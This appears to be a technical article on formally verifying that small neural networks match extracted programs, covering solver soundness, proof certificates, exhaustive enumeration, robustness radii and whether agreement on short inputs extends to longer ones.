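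When D is small, the researcher can also run the network on every input in it. Somani does this in PyTorch to guard against errors in the export. An exhaustive run detects every flipped decision, but only for the hardware, precision, software and batch size used.

### Wrong answers from the solver

Solvers have bugs, and specialised verifiers also do much of their arithmetic in floating point. At the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported verifying every problem in one set. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that these results later proved unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used another solver. No competing tool had found a counterexample in that set, so comparing the tools' answers could not expose the error.

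Zhou and colleagues tested verifiers by planting counterexamples. They trained 26 networks to misclassify chosen inputs, and made those inputs hard to find with the quick searches that verifiers usually try first. The 206 hidden counterexamples exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Kaulen and colleagues included a version of this benchmark in the 2025 competition. Every problem in that version has a counterexample, so an "unsatisfiable" answer probably indicates a bug.

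The researcher can test a small disagreement query the same way, by changing the toggle program's answer on a single sequence, such as 111, and running the query again. The solver should now return 111. If it returns "unsatisfiable", there is a mistake in the domain constraints, the encoder or the solver.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A solver can support an "unsatisfiable" answer with a proof certificate, a record of steps that a separate program checks. The checker does not search, so it can be much smaller than the solver. With this check, a bug in the solver can no longer make a wrong answer pass. However, the certificate covers only the formula, so if the encoder transposed a weight matrix by mistake, the proof would still pass.

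For Boolean formulas this is well established. The solver records each clause it derives, with hints about the earlier clauses it follows from. For example, q follows from "p or q" and "(not p) or q". *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) describes LRAT, a format for such records that has a formally verified checker, and cites results in which checking the proof was faster than solving the formula.

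A list of multipliers is enough to prove that a set of linear constraints has no solution. Take x + 2y ≤ 4, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 3/2, and write the last two as −x ≤ −2 and −y ≤ −3/2. Multiplying the three inequalities by 1, 1 and 2 and adding them gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false. The list (1, 1, 2) therefore proves that these constraints have no solution, and checking it does not depend on how the solver found it.

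ReLUs require case splits, so the certificate becomes a tree, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains. Each branching point splits a ReLU into its two phases, and each endpoint has its own list of multipliers. The tree for the earlier proof that y never exceeds 1 in the quotation network could have three endpoints. One covers the case where ReLU(s − 1) is inactive, and the other two cover the phases of ReLU(s − 2) when ReLU(s − 1) is active. The first needs no further split because s ≤ 1 forces ReLU(s − 2) to be inactive. *PICID* (2025) calls such a deduction of one bound from another a lemma, and the certificate must justify it separately. The checker verifies the arithmetic at each endpoint and confirms that the splits cover every case.

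Marabou can produce such trees. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) note that Marabou's original checker was part of the solver itself and argue that a checker should ideally be proved correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports the first checker for neural-network verification that has been proved correct, and says that other solvers still need equivalent support.

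Certificate size is another obstacle. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), a certificate grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons, so even a small network's certificate may need a lot of memory.

Marabou's certificates also do not cover a candidate program's flags and state machines unless the researcher can express them in Marabou's input format. For a mixed query, the proof would have to come from a general-purpose solver such as Z3 or cvc5, both of which can record proofs. Running the query through both solvers takes less work than checking a proof, but it cannot detect an error that they share.

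## Solver search compared with running every input

If D is small, the researcher can run both the network and the program on every input and compare their answers. This makes the solver unnecessary and also guards against export errors. The main limit is the number of inputs.

### How many inputs there are

If D contains every sequence of 1 to L tokens over a vocabulary of V tokens, its size is

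V + V² + … + Vᴸ = V(Vᴸ − 1)/(V − 1)

With six symbols and lengths from one to seven, there are 6 + 36 + 216 + 1,296 + 7,776 + 46,656 + 279,936 = 335,922 possible sequences, which is the size of the histogram domain that Lee and colleagues used. Sequences of length seven make up five-sixths of the total, and allowing length eight would multiply the total by about six.

The times in this table assume 10,000 inputs per second, a modest rate for a small network that processes inputs in batches:

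| Vocabulary | Length | Inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 to 6 | 19,530 | 2 seconds |
| 6 | 1 to 7 | 335,922 | 34 seconds |
| 4 | 10 | 1,048,576 | 105 seconds |
| 4 | 15 | 1,073,741,824 | 30 hours |
| 50,257 | 2 | 2,525,766,049 | 70 hours |
| 50,257 | 10 | about 10⁴⁷ | about 3 × 10³⁵ years |

The last two rows use GPT-2's vocabulary. There are more two-token sequences in that vocabulary than fifteen-symbol sequences over a four-symbol alphabet, so restricting the vocabulary matters even more than keeping the sequences short.

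### The solver against a loop

Lee and colleagues tried both methods on a program for the double histogram task. For each value in a list, the program outputs how many distinct values, including itself, occur as often as that value. For [1, 5, 1, 2] the output is [1, 2, 1, 2], because only 1 occurs twice, while 5 and 2 each occur once.

The marker at the beginning of a sequence counts toward its length, so a total length of seven means six values and 46,656 inputs. Z3 took 5,923 seconds (about 100 minutes) to rule out a failure at that length, or about one second for every eight inputs. At total length eight, Z3 had not finished after eight hours. Running the extracted Python on all 279,936 inputs instead found no failure.

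The time-out doesn't prove that the solver's time grows faster than the domain. Length eight has six times as many inputs, and six times 5,923 seconds is almost ten hours, so a solver whose time grew in proportion to D would also have exceeded the time limit. Lee and colleagues warn against deriving a general law from one program and one encoding.

The ten-bit networks of Eleftheriadis and colleagues have a much smaller domain of 1,024 strings, but Z3 timed out on the largest pair. That pair has 8,344 weights and biases in total, so running both networks on every string would take about 8.5 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

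That comparison may be unfair to Z3. The paper's general encoding only requires each input to lie between two bounds. If Z3 could also assign inputs fractions between 0 and 1, it was solving a harder problem than checking agreement on 1,024 strings.

The solver had no clear advantage on larger domains either. In one bracket task, Lee and colleagues used sequences of 15 brackets of two types, giving 1.07 billion possible inputs (the table's fourth row). The solver found a real counterexample to a two-layer program, but that program got 4.25 per cent of its test sample wrong, so a tester drawing similar inputs would expect a failure within about 24 tries. For a six-layer model on the same task, the solver reached its time limit, while an ordinary test found the failure.

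A solver is most useful when failures are rare and the domain is too large to run. None of these experiments combined the two.

### Counting every failure

Running every input also shows how many failures there are and what they have in common. In the histogram model with 42 failures, Lee and colleagues found that 36 were among the 216 inputs whose most frequent value occurs six times. The other six failures were the six inputs that repeat one value seven times. After retraining on more inputs with high counts, five models had no failures in the domain.

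The sorting results were less tidy. These are the failures among all 19,530 inputs for five random seeds, which set the starting point of training:

| Training examples | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 20 | 11.0 |
| Selected mixture | 68 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 15.0 |
| Same mixture, larger share of added examples | 1 | 22 | 5 | 14 | 16 | 11.6 |

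The selected mixture produced one model with no failures. Three seeds had fewer failures than with ordinary training, but the first had so many more that the average number of failures rose. With a larger share of the added examples, the fourth model then had 14 failures.

A uniform sample of 2,000 inputs would miss all 42 histogram failures with probability (1 − 42/335,922)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78. A tester would need about 24,000 draws for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one input failed, the tester would have to run 95 per cent of the domain for the same chance, and running all of it would take little more work.

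The way a test generator picks inputs can make this worse. If it first picks a length from 1 to 7 with equal probability and then fills in the symbols, only a seventh of its inputs have length 7, compared with five-sixths of D. The chance that 2,000 draws miss all six inputs made of seven identical symbols then rises from 96.5 per cent with uniform sampling to 99.4 per cent.

A tester who suspects that inputs with high counts fail can do much better by sampling only those inputs. Some value occurs six or seven times in 222 inputs, and 42 of these fail. Twenty different inputs chosen at random from this group would include a failure about 99 per cent of the time. This approach only helps with kinds of failure that the tester has already thought of.

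### The answer table

The same arithmetic raises a problem for surrogates. Somani trains a surrogate to copy a circuit and checks their agreement over the bounded domain. The solver then compares a candidate program with the surrogate. If the first check covers all of D, someone has already run the circuit on every input, and its recorded answers form a complete table. The program can be compared with that table directly:

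```
table = {x: circuit(x) for x in D}
failures = [x for x in D if program(x) != table[x]]
```

An empty list of disagreements proves that the program and the circuit, as it ran, agree on every input in the bounded domain. This check needs neither the surrogate nor the solver. For sequences of 5 to 10 tokens over an alphabet of four, the table of answers has 1,397,760 entries and takes up about 1.4 megabytes at one byte per answer.

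The table can also replace the solver in counterexample-guided synthesis. The search tests each candidate against the table, stops at the first mismatch, and checks that input early when testing later candidates. Most wrong programs fail within a few inputs, so the search rarely goes through the whole table.

If D is too large to list, the researcher cannot run every input to check that the surrogate matches the circuit. The solver may still prove that the program matches the surrogate, but this doesn't prove that the program matches the circuit. If the researcher can check the surrogate on every input, the solver isn't needed to compare the program with the circuit. Encoding the circuit itself avoids the problem when the circuit is simple enough.

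Somani concedes that enumeration is enough to compare decisions on a finite list of prompts. He defends verification for other reasons, including claims about continuous changes to the network's internal values.

### Domains too large to list

A solver can sometimes check a very large domain in a few steps, because one deduction can rule out many inputs at once. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, sequences of 100 tokens in which each token is 0 or 1. The network answers "open" when ReLU(s) > 1/2, where s is the sum of the tokens, and the program answers "open" when at least one token is 1.

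Suppose the program returns "not open" and the network returns "open". Then every token is 0, so s = 0, which contradicts the network's output. Now suppose the program returns "open" and the network returns "not open". Then s is at most 1/2. No token is negative, so each token is at most 1/2 and must be 0, which contradicts the program's output. These two deductions prove bounded equivalence on the whole domain.

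The toggle program is much harder at this length. If the solver has to follow the program's flag through individual sequences, it has no advantage over running them. It is hard to predict which of these two cases a trained network will resemble, though the double histogram result suggests that easy proofs are not typical.

### Constants chosen by the solver

Solving for a template's constants is another use that a plain loop cannot always match. Suppose a researcher thinks the quotation network compares a weighted sum with a threshold, so that it answers "open" when at₁ + bt₂ + ct₃ ≥ θ. There are infinitely many values to try for a, b, c and θ, but the network's recorded answers turn the question into a few inequalities:

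| Input | Network's answer | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | not open | 0 < θ |
| 100 | open | a ≥ θ |
| 010 | open | b ≥ θ |
| 110 | not open | a + b < θ |

Together, the second and third constraints give a + b ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ > θ, so this contradicts the fourth constraint. The solver can therefore report that no choice of constants works, which trial and error could not prove.

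*Can you train a neural network using an SMT solver? (2018)* reports training a network this way and advises readers not to. Finding all the weights of a network is a larger problem than finding a few constants in a short program. With several layers, the formula also becomes nonlinear, because it multiplies unknown weights by values that depend on other unknown weights.

### Four properties of a small circuit

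Somani checks more than equivalence. He trained a model of about 8,000 parameters on two tasks, choosing the right closing quotation mark and choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket. Each task has 128 inputs. He extracted a circuit for each task, with three connections between components for quotation marks and six for brackets, and verified four properties of both:

| Property | What it states | Can a loop check it? |
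|---|---|---|
| Projected equivalence | The circuit and the program choose the same candidate token on every input in D | Yes |
| Edge necessity | Removing any one connection changes the decision on at least one input | Yes |
| Invariance | Inputs that differ only in ways declared irrelevant get the same decision | Yes |
| Robustness | No small change to the values entering the last step changes the decision | No |

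He says that running the 128 inputs is enough to establish equivalence, so the solver's result mainly checks the extraction and the encoding. He considers the solver useful for the searches behind edge necessity and for robustness. But edge necessity doesn't really need a solver on a domain this small, because for the circuit with three connections, removing each in turn and running all the inputs takes 384 runs.

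Robustness is different because even one input has infinitely many possible changes. The values in question are the final residual, the list r of numbers from which the model computes its logits. If the model has no normalisation step after r, the logit of token t is uₜ · r + bₜ, where uₜ is a fixed list of weights and bₜ a bias. Suppose token y wins with a margin m over token t, and each number in r may change by at most ε. The worst change moves every number in the direction that hurts y, which reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute differences between u_y and uₜ. The decision against t is therefore safe when

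m > ε ‖u_y − uₜ‖₁

where ‖ ‖₁ stands for that sum. Dividing the margin by the sum gives the largest safe change against t, and the smallest such value over all competing tokens is the robustness radius:

ρ = min over t ≠ y of m / ‖u_y − uₜ‖₁

For example, let the single quotation mark have weights (2, −1) and the double mark (0.5, 1), with no biases, and let r = (1, 0.2). The logits are 1.8 and 0.7, so the margin is 1.1. The weights differ by 1.5 and 2, which add up to 3.5, so ρ = 1.1/3.5 ≈ 0.314. Lowering the first number in r by ρ and raising the second by ρ makes the two logits equal.

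The formula depends on there being no normalisation after r. Somani first used BandNorm, a normalisation step made of linear pieces. His verifier had to prove that the permitted changes stayed within one piece before it could prove anything about the decision. When he retrained the model with BandNorm, the verifier returned "unknown" for both tasks because, even for changes of 0.001, half the inputs lay too close to a boundary between pieces. He found no input on which the decision changed. A version without normalisation passed for every size of change he tried, up to 0.01.

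### Checking 1,280 prompts without a search

In Somani's GPT-2-scale circuit, a program replaces an attention head. His older encoding took about 494 seconds to build the formula for one prompt. At that rate, building the formulas for all 1,280 prompts would take more than a week.

The later method, which he calls folding, uses the known tokens of each prompt to determine which positions the program head attends to. The verifier calculates the input to each LeakyReLU as an exact fraction, whose sign determines which linear piece applies. It continues in this way until it has the exact logits, so the remaining formula only compares known numbers. To check robustness, the verifier keeps the change to r as an unknown and applies the inequality above.

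The whole check took 66.61 seconds, with about 16 spent preparing the circuit and 51 processing the 1,280 prompts. The solver's search took no measurable time because nothing was left to search. The method effectively runs every input, using exact fractions instead of the hardware's rounded arithmetic. This avoids most of the computation a solver would usually need, but the result covers only the listed prompts, so any new prompt needs its own calculation.

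The smallest robustness radius was 0.01515 and the median was 0.0226. The standard deviations that Somani measured when he removed the model's normalisation were about 0.303 near the output. The smallest radius is about a twentieth of that, so the guarantee covers fairly small changes. Because these are changes to internal values, the guarantee doesn't imply that the decision would stay the same if the prompt were reworded.

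### Proofs that use the network's structure

Someone who understands how a network works may be able to prove something about its behaviour on every input while running it on only a fraction of them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers trained to return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running one model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs.

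Each model has one attention head and no feed-forward layers. The head gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the numbers it attends to. Gross and colleagues used the structure of this calculation to prove that if a model is right on certain inputs, it must also be right on others. For example, the input (5, 9, 40, 12) has 40 as its largest number and 12 as its last. If the model is right on the related inputs that contain 40, 12 and at most one of the other two numbers, such as (5, 5, 40, 12) and (9, 40, 9, 12), it must also be right on the original.

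The proof needs to consider only combinations of three numbers. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than running every input, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.31 per cent.

Shorter proofs avoid going through the combinations of three by bounding different parts of the calculation separately, using the worst case for each. This took about 2²¹ operations, but the guaranteed accuracy fell to 70.2 per cent.

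As with interval arithmetic, most of the loss comes from combining worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose one part of a score is 0 when y = 1 and 10 when y = 2, while another is 10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2. Their sum is always 10, but adding their separate minimums gives 0. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the average effect of y from one part to the other before taking the minimums, which gives the correct value of 10 in this example. Without this adjustment, their 70.2 per cent guarantee would have been 34.9 per cent.

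Gross and colleagues found that the problem became severe when they simplified several weight matrices at once. Each simplification caused a small error, but the worst possible combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee became useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a real network.

These proofs guarantee a minimum accuracy, which is weaker than bounded equivalence. The average guarantee of 95.31 per cent leaves nearly 800,000 inputs unsettled, although the typical model gets only about 13,000 wrong. Someone who wanted bounded equivalence could run the model on the unsettled inputs, which would take about a twentieth of the computation needed to run every input. The method also takes much more human effort than writing a loop to run every input, and Gross and colleagues have not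 yet extended it to larger transformers with feed-forward layers.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

For two similar networks, such as a network and a pruned copy, a further shortcut is to bound the difference between their outputs directly. Suppose one network multiplies its input x by 2 and the other by 2.01, with x between 0 and 10. The difference is 0.01x, so it is at most 0.1. Bounding each output separately gives ranges of 0 to 20 and 0 to 20.1, which would allow a difference of up to 20.1.

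Differential verification tracks this difference through the layers. If x₁ and x₂ are the values entering a layer in the two networks, and W and b are the layer's weights and biases, the difference before the ReLUs is

W₁(x₁ − x₂) + (W₁ − W₂)x₂ + (b₁ − b₂)

Paulsen and colleagues introduced the approach in 2020 with the tool ReluDiff. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents a newer tool, VeryDiff, which handles each pair of ReLUs according to their phases. If both are active, the difference stays the same, and if both are inactive, it becomes zero. When the phases are uncertain, the tool sometimes has to approximate the difference.

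This works well for proving that two networks' outputs are numerically close. On one set of aircraft networks, VeryDiff proved closeness in 150 cases and α,β-CROWN in 121. On problems that both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically about 15 times faster.

Bounding the difference between two networks' logits did not help Teuber and colleagues prove that the networks always choose the same answer, and even slowed the proof. Suppose each logit can differ by up to 0.1 between the networks. If the first network's top logit leads by only 0.05, the second may choose differently, however accurately the tool calculated the bound. A claim about every input in a continuous region usually has to cover such near-ties.

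Teuber and colleagues require two networks to agree only on inputs where the first is confident. If softmax gives the first network's answer a probability of at least 0.9, that answer's logit exceeds every other by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The second network must then give the same answer if each of its logits is within 1 of the first network's, because differences of that size reduce the lead by at most 2. With this restriction, VeryDiff proved 77 cases on a particle-physics benchmark, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN.

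This method cannot answer the disagreement query directly because a program has no layers to pair with the network's. It may be more useful when someone prunes or retrains a network that a program already matches. If the old and new networks' logits differ by less than half of the old network's smallest margin on D, every decision stays the same, so the program still matches. However, if the domain is small enough to list, running the new network on every input is easier.

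## Whether agreement on short sequences extends to longer ones

The quotation network and the toggle program agree on every sequence of up to three tokens. The network has one input weight for each of three positions, so running it on four tokens requires a fourth weight, and the obvious choice is another 1. The sum s can then reach 4. On the sequence 1111,

y = ReLU(4) − 2 ReLU(3) + 2 ReLU(2) = 4 − 6 + 4 = 2

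The network therefore outputs "open", although the fourth mark closes the quotation that the third one opened. The program flips its flag four times and correctly outputs "not open".

The length-3 proof cannot detect this failure because the network answers correctly for every s up to 3. But past s = 2 all three ReLUs stay active and y = s − 2 keeps rising, so the network answers "open" for every sequence with three or more marks. That answer is wrong for 1 of the 16 sequences of length 4 and for 466 of the 1,024 sequences of length 10.

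A fourth ReLU, −2 ReLU(s − 3), corrects the answer for 1111, but the new network fails on 11111. In general, a zigzag of this kind with L ReLUs agrees with the toggle up to length L and fails at length L + 1.

### When a short check settles every length

A finite automaton is a state machine with finitely many states, each with a fixed answer. The toggle is a finite automaton with two states. The quotation network, extended in the obvious way to any length, behaves like an automaton with four states: s = 0, 1, 2, and 3 or more. The last state covers every larger sum because the answer never changes after s = 3.

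If two automata with m and n states disagree on any sequence, they disagree on one of length at most m + n − 2. For the network and the toggle, this bound is 4 + 2 − 2 = 4. Checking all sequences up to length 4 would therefore have shown whether they agree on sequences of every length, which checking only up to length 3 could not do.

The proof, usually credited to Edward Moore, sorts the states of both automata into groups. It starts with two groups, one for each answer. In each round, two states stay together only if, for every token, their next states were in the same group. After k rounds, two states share a group exactly when they lead to the same answers on all sequences of up to k tokens. If a round splits no group, no later round can split one. Each round that splits a group adds at least one more. There are two groups at the start and at most m + n at the end, so at most m + n −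 2 rounds can split a group.

In the quotation example, let 0, 1, 2 and 3 be the network's states, and let F and T be the program's states, with the flag false or true:

| Sequences up to length | Groups |
|---|---|
| 0 | {0, 2, F} {1, 3, T} |
| 1 | {0, 2, F} {1, T} {3} |
| 2 | {0, F} {2} {1, T} {3} |
| 3 | {0, F} {2} {1} {T} {3} |
| 4 | {0} {F} {2} {1} {T} {3} |

The two starting states, 0 and F, separate only in the fourth round, which is as late as the theorem allows.

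*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) uses the equal-size case of this bound to study how long training sequences must be before the simplest rule that fits them is correct at every length. For automata with at most c states, length 2c − 2 is enough.

They also prove that a sufficient length can be computed from the complexity of the programs in a class exactly when some algorithm can decide whether any two programs in that class are equivalent. One direction holds because running both programs on every input up to a sufficient length decides whether they are equivalent. No algorithm can decide equivalence for context-free grammars, the kind of rules that describe nested brackets. So although a sufficient length exists for grammars of each size, no algorithm can compute one.

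To use the automaton bound, a researcher has to know both n, the number of states in the program, and m, the number of states in the network. Reading the program gives n but not m.

### Why trained networks seldom come with a bound

Many ReLU networks have no defined behaviour on longer inputs. For example, a surrogate trained on sequences of up to ten tokens has no input for an eleventh. Someone could extend the quotation network with another weight of 1 because its weights were all 1, but if training had produced 0.98, 1.03 and 0.99, the correct fourth weight would be unclear.

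Transformers use the same weights at every position, so they can read inputs of different lengths. However, many of them add a position embedding, a list of numbers learned separately for each position. A position that never occurred in training has an untrained embedding or none. Rules can depend on position even in networks that convert to code. In one of the frequency-ranking programs of Lee and colleagues, a head counts the 4s in the input when it fills the first two positions of the answer, and it has separate rules for other positions. Checking those rules doesn't establish whether the network and the program agree at positions that have no rule yet.

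Another difficulty is that a network's internal sums can grow without limit. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a list of numbers as its memory. Bollig describes it as an infinite automaton because those numbers can take infinitely many values. Bollig's notes also cover the undecidability of the emptiness problem, which means that no algorithm can determine for every recurrent network whether it accepts any sequence at all. A network accepts some sequence exactly when it differs from a program that rejects everything, so no general formula can calculate from a recurrent network's size what length of sequence is enough to check.

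Real hardware has finite memory, but this rarely makes an exhaustive check practical. If a recurrent network's memory is a single 32-bit number, it has up to 2³² states. Comparing it with the toggle would require checking sequences of up to 4,294,967,296 tokens.

A small number of ReLUs does not guarantee a short bound either. Suppose a network answers "open" when

ReLU(s) − 10 ReLU(s − 1000) > 1/2

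The network agrees with the program "at least one mark" on every sequence of up to 1,111 tokens. On a sequence of 1,112 marks, the left side is 1,112 − 1,120 = −8, so the network answers "not open". The second ReLU is inactive on all sequences of up to 1,000 tokens, so a check on those sequences cannot test what happens when it becomes active. A ReLU that is inactive on all of D is therefore worth examining before anyone relies on the network outside D.

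Chen and colleagues do obtain bounds for some programs that count without limit. These programs belong to C-RASP, a language whose power lies between that of transformers with limited numerical precision and that of transformers with unlimited precision. The simplest programs they study count the 1s in a sequence of length n and answer "yes" when

a·s − b·n − d > 0

Here a, b and d are integers with absolute value at most T. The sufficient length grows at most in proportion to T². For programs with two layers and K heads, it is at most T raised to a power proportional to K.

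These bounds can exceed the lengths people usually check. For example, the programs "more than half of the tokens are 1" (2s − n > 0) and "more than 11/21 of the tokens are 1" (21s − 11n > 0) agree on all 2,097,150 sequences of up to 20 tokens. They first disagree at length 21, on sequences with exactly eleven 1s.

### Completeness thresholds

In bounded model checking, the method that introduced unrolling, a completeness threshold is a number of steps large enough that if no failure occurs within them, none occurs later.

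One way to find a threshold is to work out how many steps it takes to reach each state by the shortest route, and take the largest of these numbers. For the quotation example, run the network and the toggle side by side and record both states after every token. Only five pairs can occur:

| Network's sum | Program's flag | Fewest tokens needed | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | 0 | agree |
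| 1 | true | 1 | agree |
| 2 | false | 2 | agree |
| 3 or more | true | 3 | agree |
| 3 or more | false | 4 | differ |

The threshold is 4, the same as the automaton bound. This method needs a finite set of reachable states, or at least a proof that no new states appear after some number of steps.

Without a threshold, the result covers only the steps checked. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, checked neural networks that control physical systems, such as a motor that keeps a pendulum upright. They asked whether the pendulum ever dips below the horizontal during the first K steps, from any valid starting position. For one of the three controllers they tested, they found a violation within the steps they could check.

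### Induction with an invariant

Induction can prove agreement at every length without any threshold. It uses an invariant, a statement about the states of the network and the program that is true at the start and stays true after every token. The invariant must also imply that the two answers match.

A small recurrent network shows how this works. Its memory h starts at 0, and for each token x it computes

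new h = ReLU(h + x) − 2 ReLU(h + x − 1)

It answers "open" when h > 1/2. The invariant is that either h = 0 and the program's flag is false, or h = 1 and the flag is true. This holds at the start, and four cases cover every possible step:

| h and flag before | Token | h and flag after |
|---|---|---|
| 0, false | 0 | 0, false |
| 0, false | 1 | 1, true |
| 1, true | 0 | 1, true |
| 1, true | 1 | 0, false |

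The network therefore agrees with the toggle at every length, although it has only two ReLUs. A solver can check the inductive step with one query, by searching for a state that satisfies the invariant and a token that leads from it to a state that violates the invariant. The query contains one copy of the network and one copy of the loop body, however long the sequences are.

"The two answers agree" is also true after every token, but this invariant is too weak for a solver to prove by induction. It allows h = 5 with the flag true, a state that no real sequence reaches. From that state, the token 0 gives h = 5 − 8 = −3, so the answers differ. The researcher has to add to the invariant that h is always 0 or 1.

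In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020), Jacoby, Barrett and Katz search for invariants automatically. Unrolling a recurrent network soon makes the query too large, so they keep a single copy of the network and replace its memory with an input whose allowed range depends on the step number t.

In their example, a neuron adds each input to its memory and applies ReLU, and every input lies between −3 and 3. The question is whether the output can reach 16 within five steps. The invariant is that the memory at step t is at most 3(t − 1). It holds at step 1, where the memory is 0. If it holds at step t, the neuron's new value is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so it also holds at step t + 1. The output is therefore at most 15 within five steps and cannot reach 16.

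That proof still limits the number of steps, because six inputs of 3 give 18 at step 6. All of their queries include such a limit, so here the invariant lets the solver check up to a high limit with little computation but does not remove the limit.

The software looks for an upper bound of the form α(t − 1), and a lower one in the same way. If a value of α does not give a true invariant, the software tries a looser bound. If the invariant is true but too weak to prove the property, it tries a tighter one. When one layer has several memory units, the bounds depend on one another, so a mixed-integer solver chooses the starting values together.

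Jacoby and colleagues tested this on networks that identify speakers from voice recordings. On a small network, they checked 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while a tool that used unrolling timed out after 24 hours. They then ran 2,850 queries on six networks of about 220 neurons to check whether small changes to the input could raise the runner-up above the winning speaker. The software proved that the changes could not do so in 1,919 cases (67 per cent) and reached no conclusion in the other 931. It generally proved fewer cases as the number of steps grew, because its linear bounds on the neurons' values kept widening while the values themselves usually did not grow much.

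Bounds on the network's memory alone are usually not enough to prove that it is equivalent to a program. The invariant for the toggle works because it relates h to the program's flag. A transformer is harder to check because it processes the whole sequence at once and has no memory that passes from one token to the next, so one would first have to rewrite its computation as a series of steps.

### Failures at different lengths

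Lee and colleagues checked their programs separately at each length and found that success at one length does not imply success at another. These are results for their selected programs, with lengths that leave out the markers at the beginning and end:

| Program | Result |
|---|---|
| Ranking by frequency | First failure at two values |
| Reversing a list | First failure at three values |
| Addition | First failure with two one-digit numbers |
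| Checking brackets (one type or two) | Failure at 15 brackets, the training length |
| Sorting, after retraining | No failure up to six values |
| Histogram, after retraining | No failure up to seven values |
| Double histogram | No failure up to seven values |

A check of the reversal program that stopped at two values would have passed. The histogram model with 42 failures is right on all 9,330 sequences of up to five values, because each failure involves a value that occurs at least six times. A check of that model that stopped at five values would also have passed.

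The clean results at the bottom of the table have limits too. The retrained histogram models answered correctly on every input up to length seven, but they cannot output eight, so they would fail on eight copies of a symbol. Lee and colleagues checked the double histogram program only on sequences of up to seven values, although its training data included sequences of eight.

A program's design can also limit the length of input it handles correctly. Lee and colleagues wrote an addition program by hand that passes carries from one column of digits to the next, one layer at a time. It needs n + 2 layers for numbers of up to n digits, so a four-layer version handles two-digit numbers, and a third digit requires a fifth layer. They do not claim that this is the most compact design, but it shows how a program with a fixed number of layers can give correct answers only up to a certain length.

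### Fresh prompts of the same kind

Agreement can also fail on new inputs that are no longer than the old ones. Somani searched a GPT-2-sized model for circuits that choose a closing quotation mark or bracket. He selected each circuit on development prompts, then ran it once on fresh prompts, which he added to the development set for the next round.

| Development prompts | Fresh prompts | Quotation circuit: correct | Bracket circuit: correct |
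|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The bracket circuit from the first round was right on all 256 of its development prompts. If its true error rate was near the 3.5 per cent measured on fresh prompts, it would answer 256 randomly chosen prompts all correctly only about once in 10,000 attempts. The development score was better because Somani had chosen the circuit for its performance on those prompts. A perfect score on the inputs used to select a circuit is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on other inputs.

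The bracket circuit in the last round got every fresh prompt right, but it kept 340 connections and all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it hardly narrows down where the behaviour comes from.

Somani then combined the 768 development prompts and the 512 fresh ones into a domain of 1,280, holding none back, and constructed a quotation circuit that is correct on all of them. A solver had found a counterexample outside this domain, on a synthetic input from an older test set with a maximum input length of three. The counterexample shows that failures outside D are not confined to long inputs, though it does not contradict the proof.

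### From an abstract alphabet to real tokens

To keep D small, researchers often let one symbol stand for a whole class of tokens, as 0 stands for any letter in the quotation example. A proof over the abstract alphabet covers the real tokens only if the network treats all tokens in a class alike, meaning that d(N, x) = d(N, x′) whenever the sequences x and x′ have the same abstract form.

The program usually meets this condition because its author wrote it in terms of the classes, but a trained network may not, since each token has its own embedding. Suppose the quotation network receives 1 for a mark, 0 for the letter a and 0.3 for the letter b. The proof with 0 for every letter still holds for sequences of marks and a's. Replacing a single a with b never changes the network's answer, so a researcher who tested only single swaps would find nothing wrong. But a mark followed by two b's gives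 s = 1.6 and y = 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, so the network answers "not open" when the quotation is open.

A solver can check a whole class at once by treating the letter's value as an unknown within a range. If every letter has a value between 0 and 1/6, the network gives the right answer on all sequences of three tokens:

| Marks | Range of s | Range of y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 | not open |
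| 1 | 1 to 4/3 | 2/3 to 1 | open |
| 2 | 2 to 13/6 | 0 to 1/6 | not open |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | open |

The proof then covers any number of letters whose values lie in that range. With real embeddings, each coordinate has its own range. If these ranges are wide, the solver may return a combination of values that is not the embedding of any token, and the researcher then has to narrow the ranges or split the class.

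The histogram task depends only on which positions hold the same symbol, so up to renaming, the 335,922 sequences of one to seven values over six symbols reduce to 1,154 patterns. Running only one sequence per pattern could miss an error, though, because a network may not treat similar symbols alike. The programs that Lee and colleagues extracted have separate rules for different symbols, and a correct rule for counting 4s does not guarantee a correct one for 5s.

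Somani's results are a similar reason for caution about larger models. Choosing a closing quotation mark and choosing a closing bracket are the same task with different symbols, because the model has to find the opening symbol and match its type. Yet in the last round of his search, the selected quotation circuit had 17 connections and the bracket circuit had 340. Renaming the symbols would not turn a proof about one circuit into a proof about the other.

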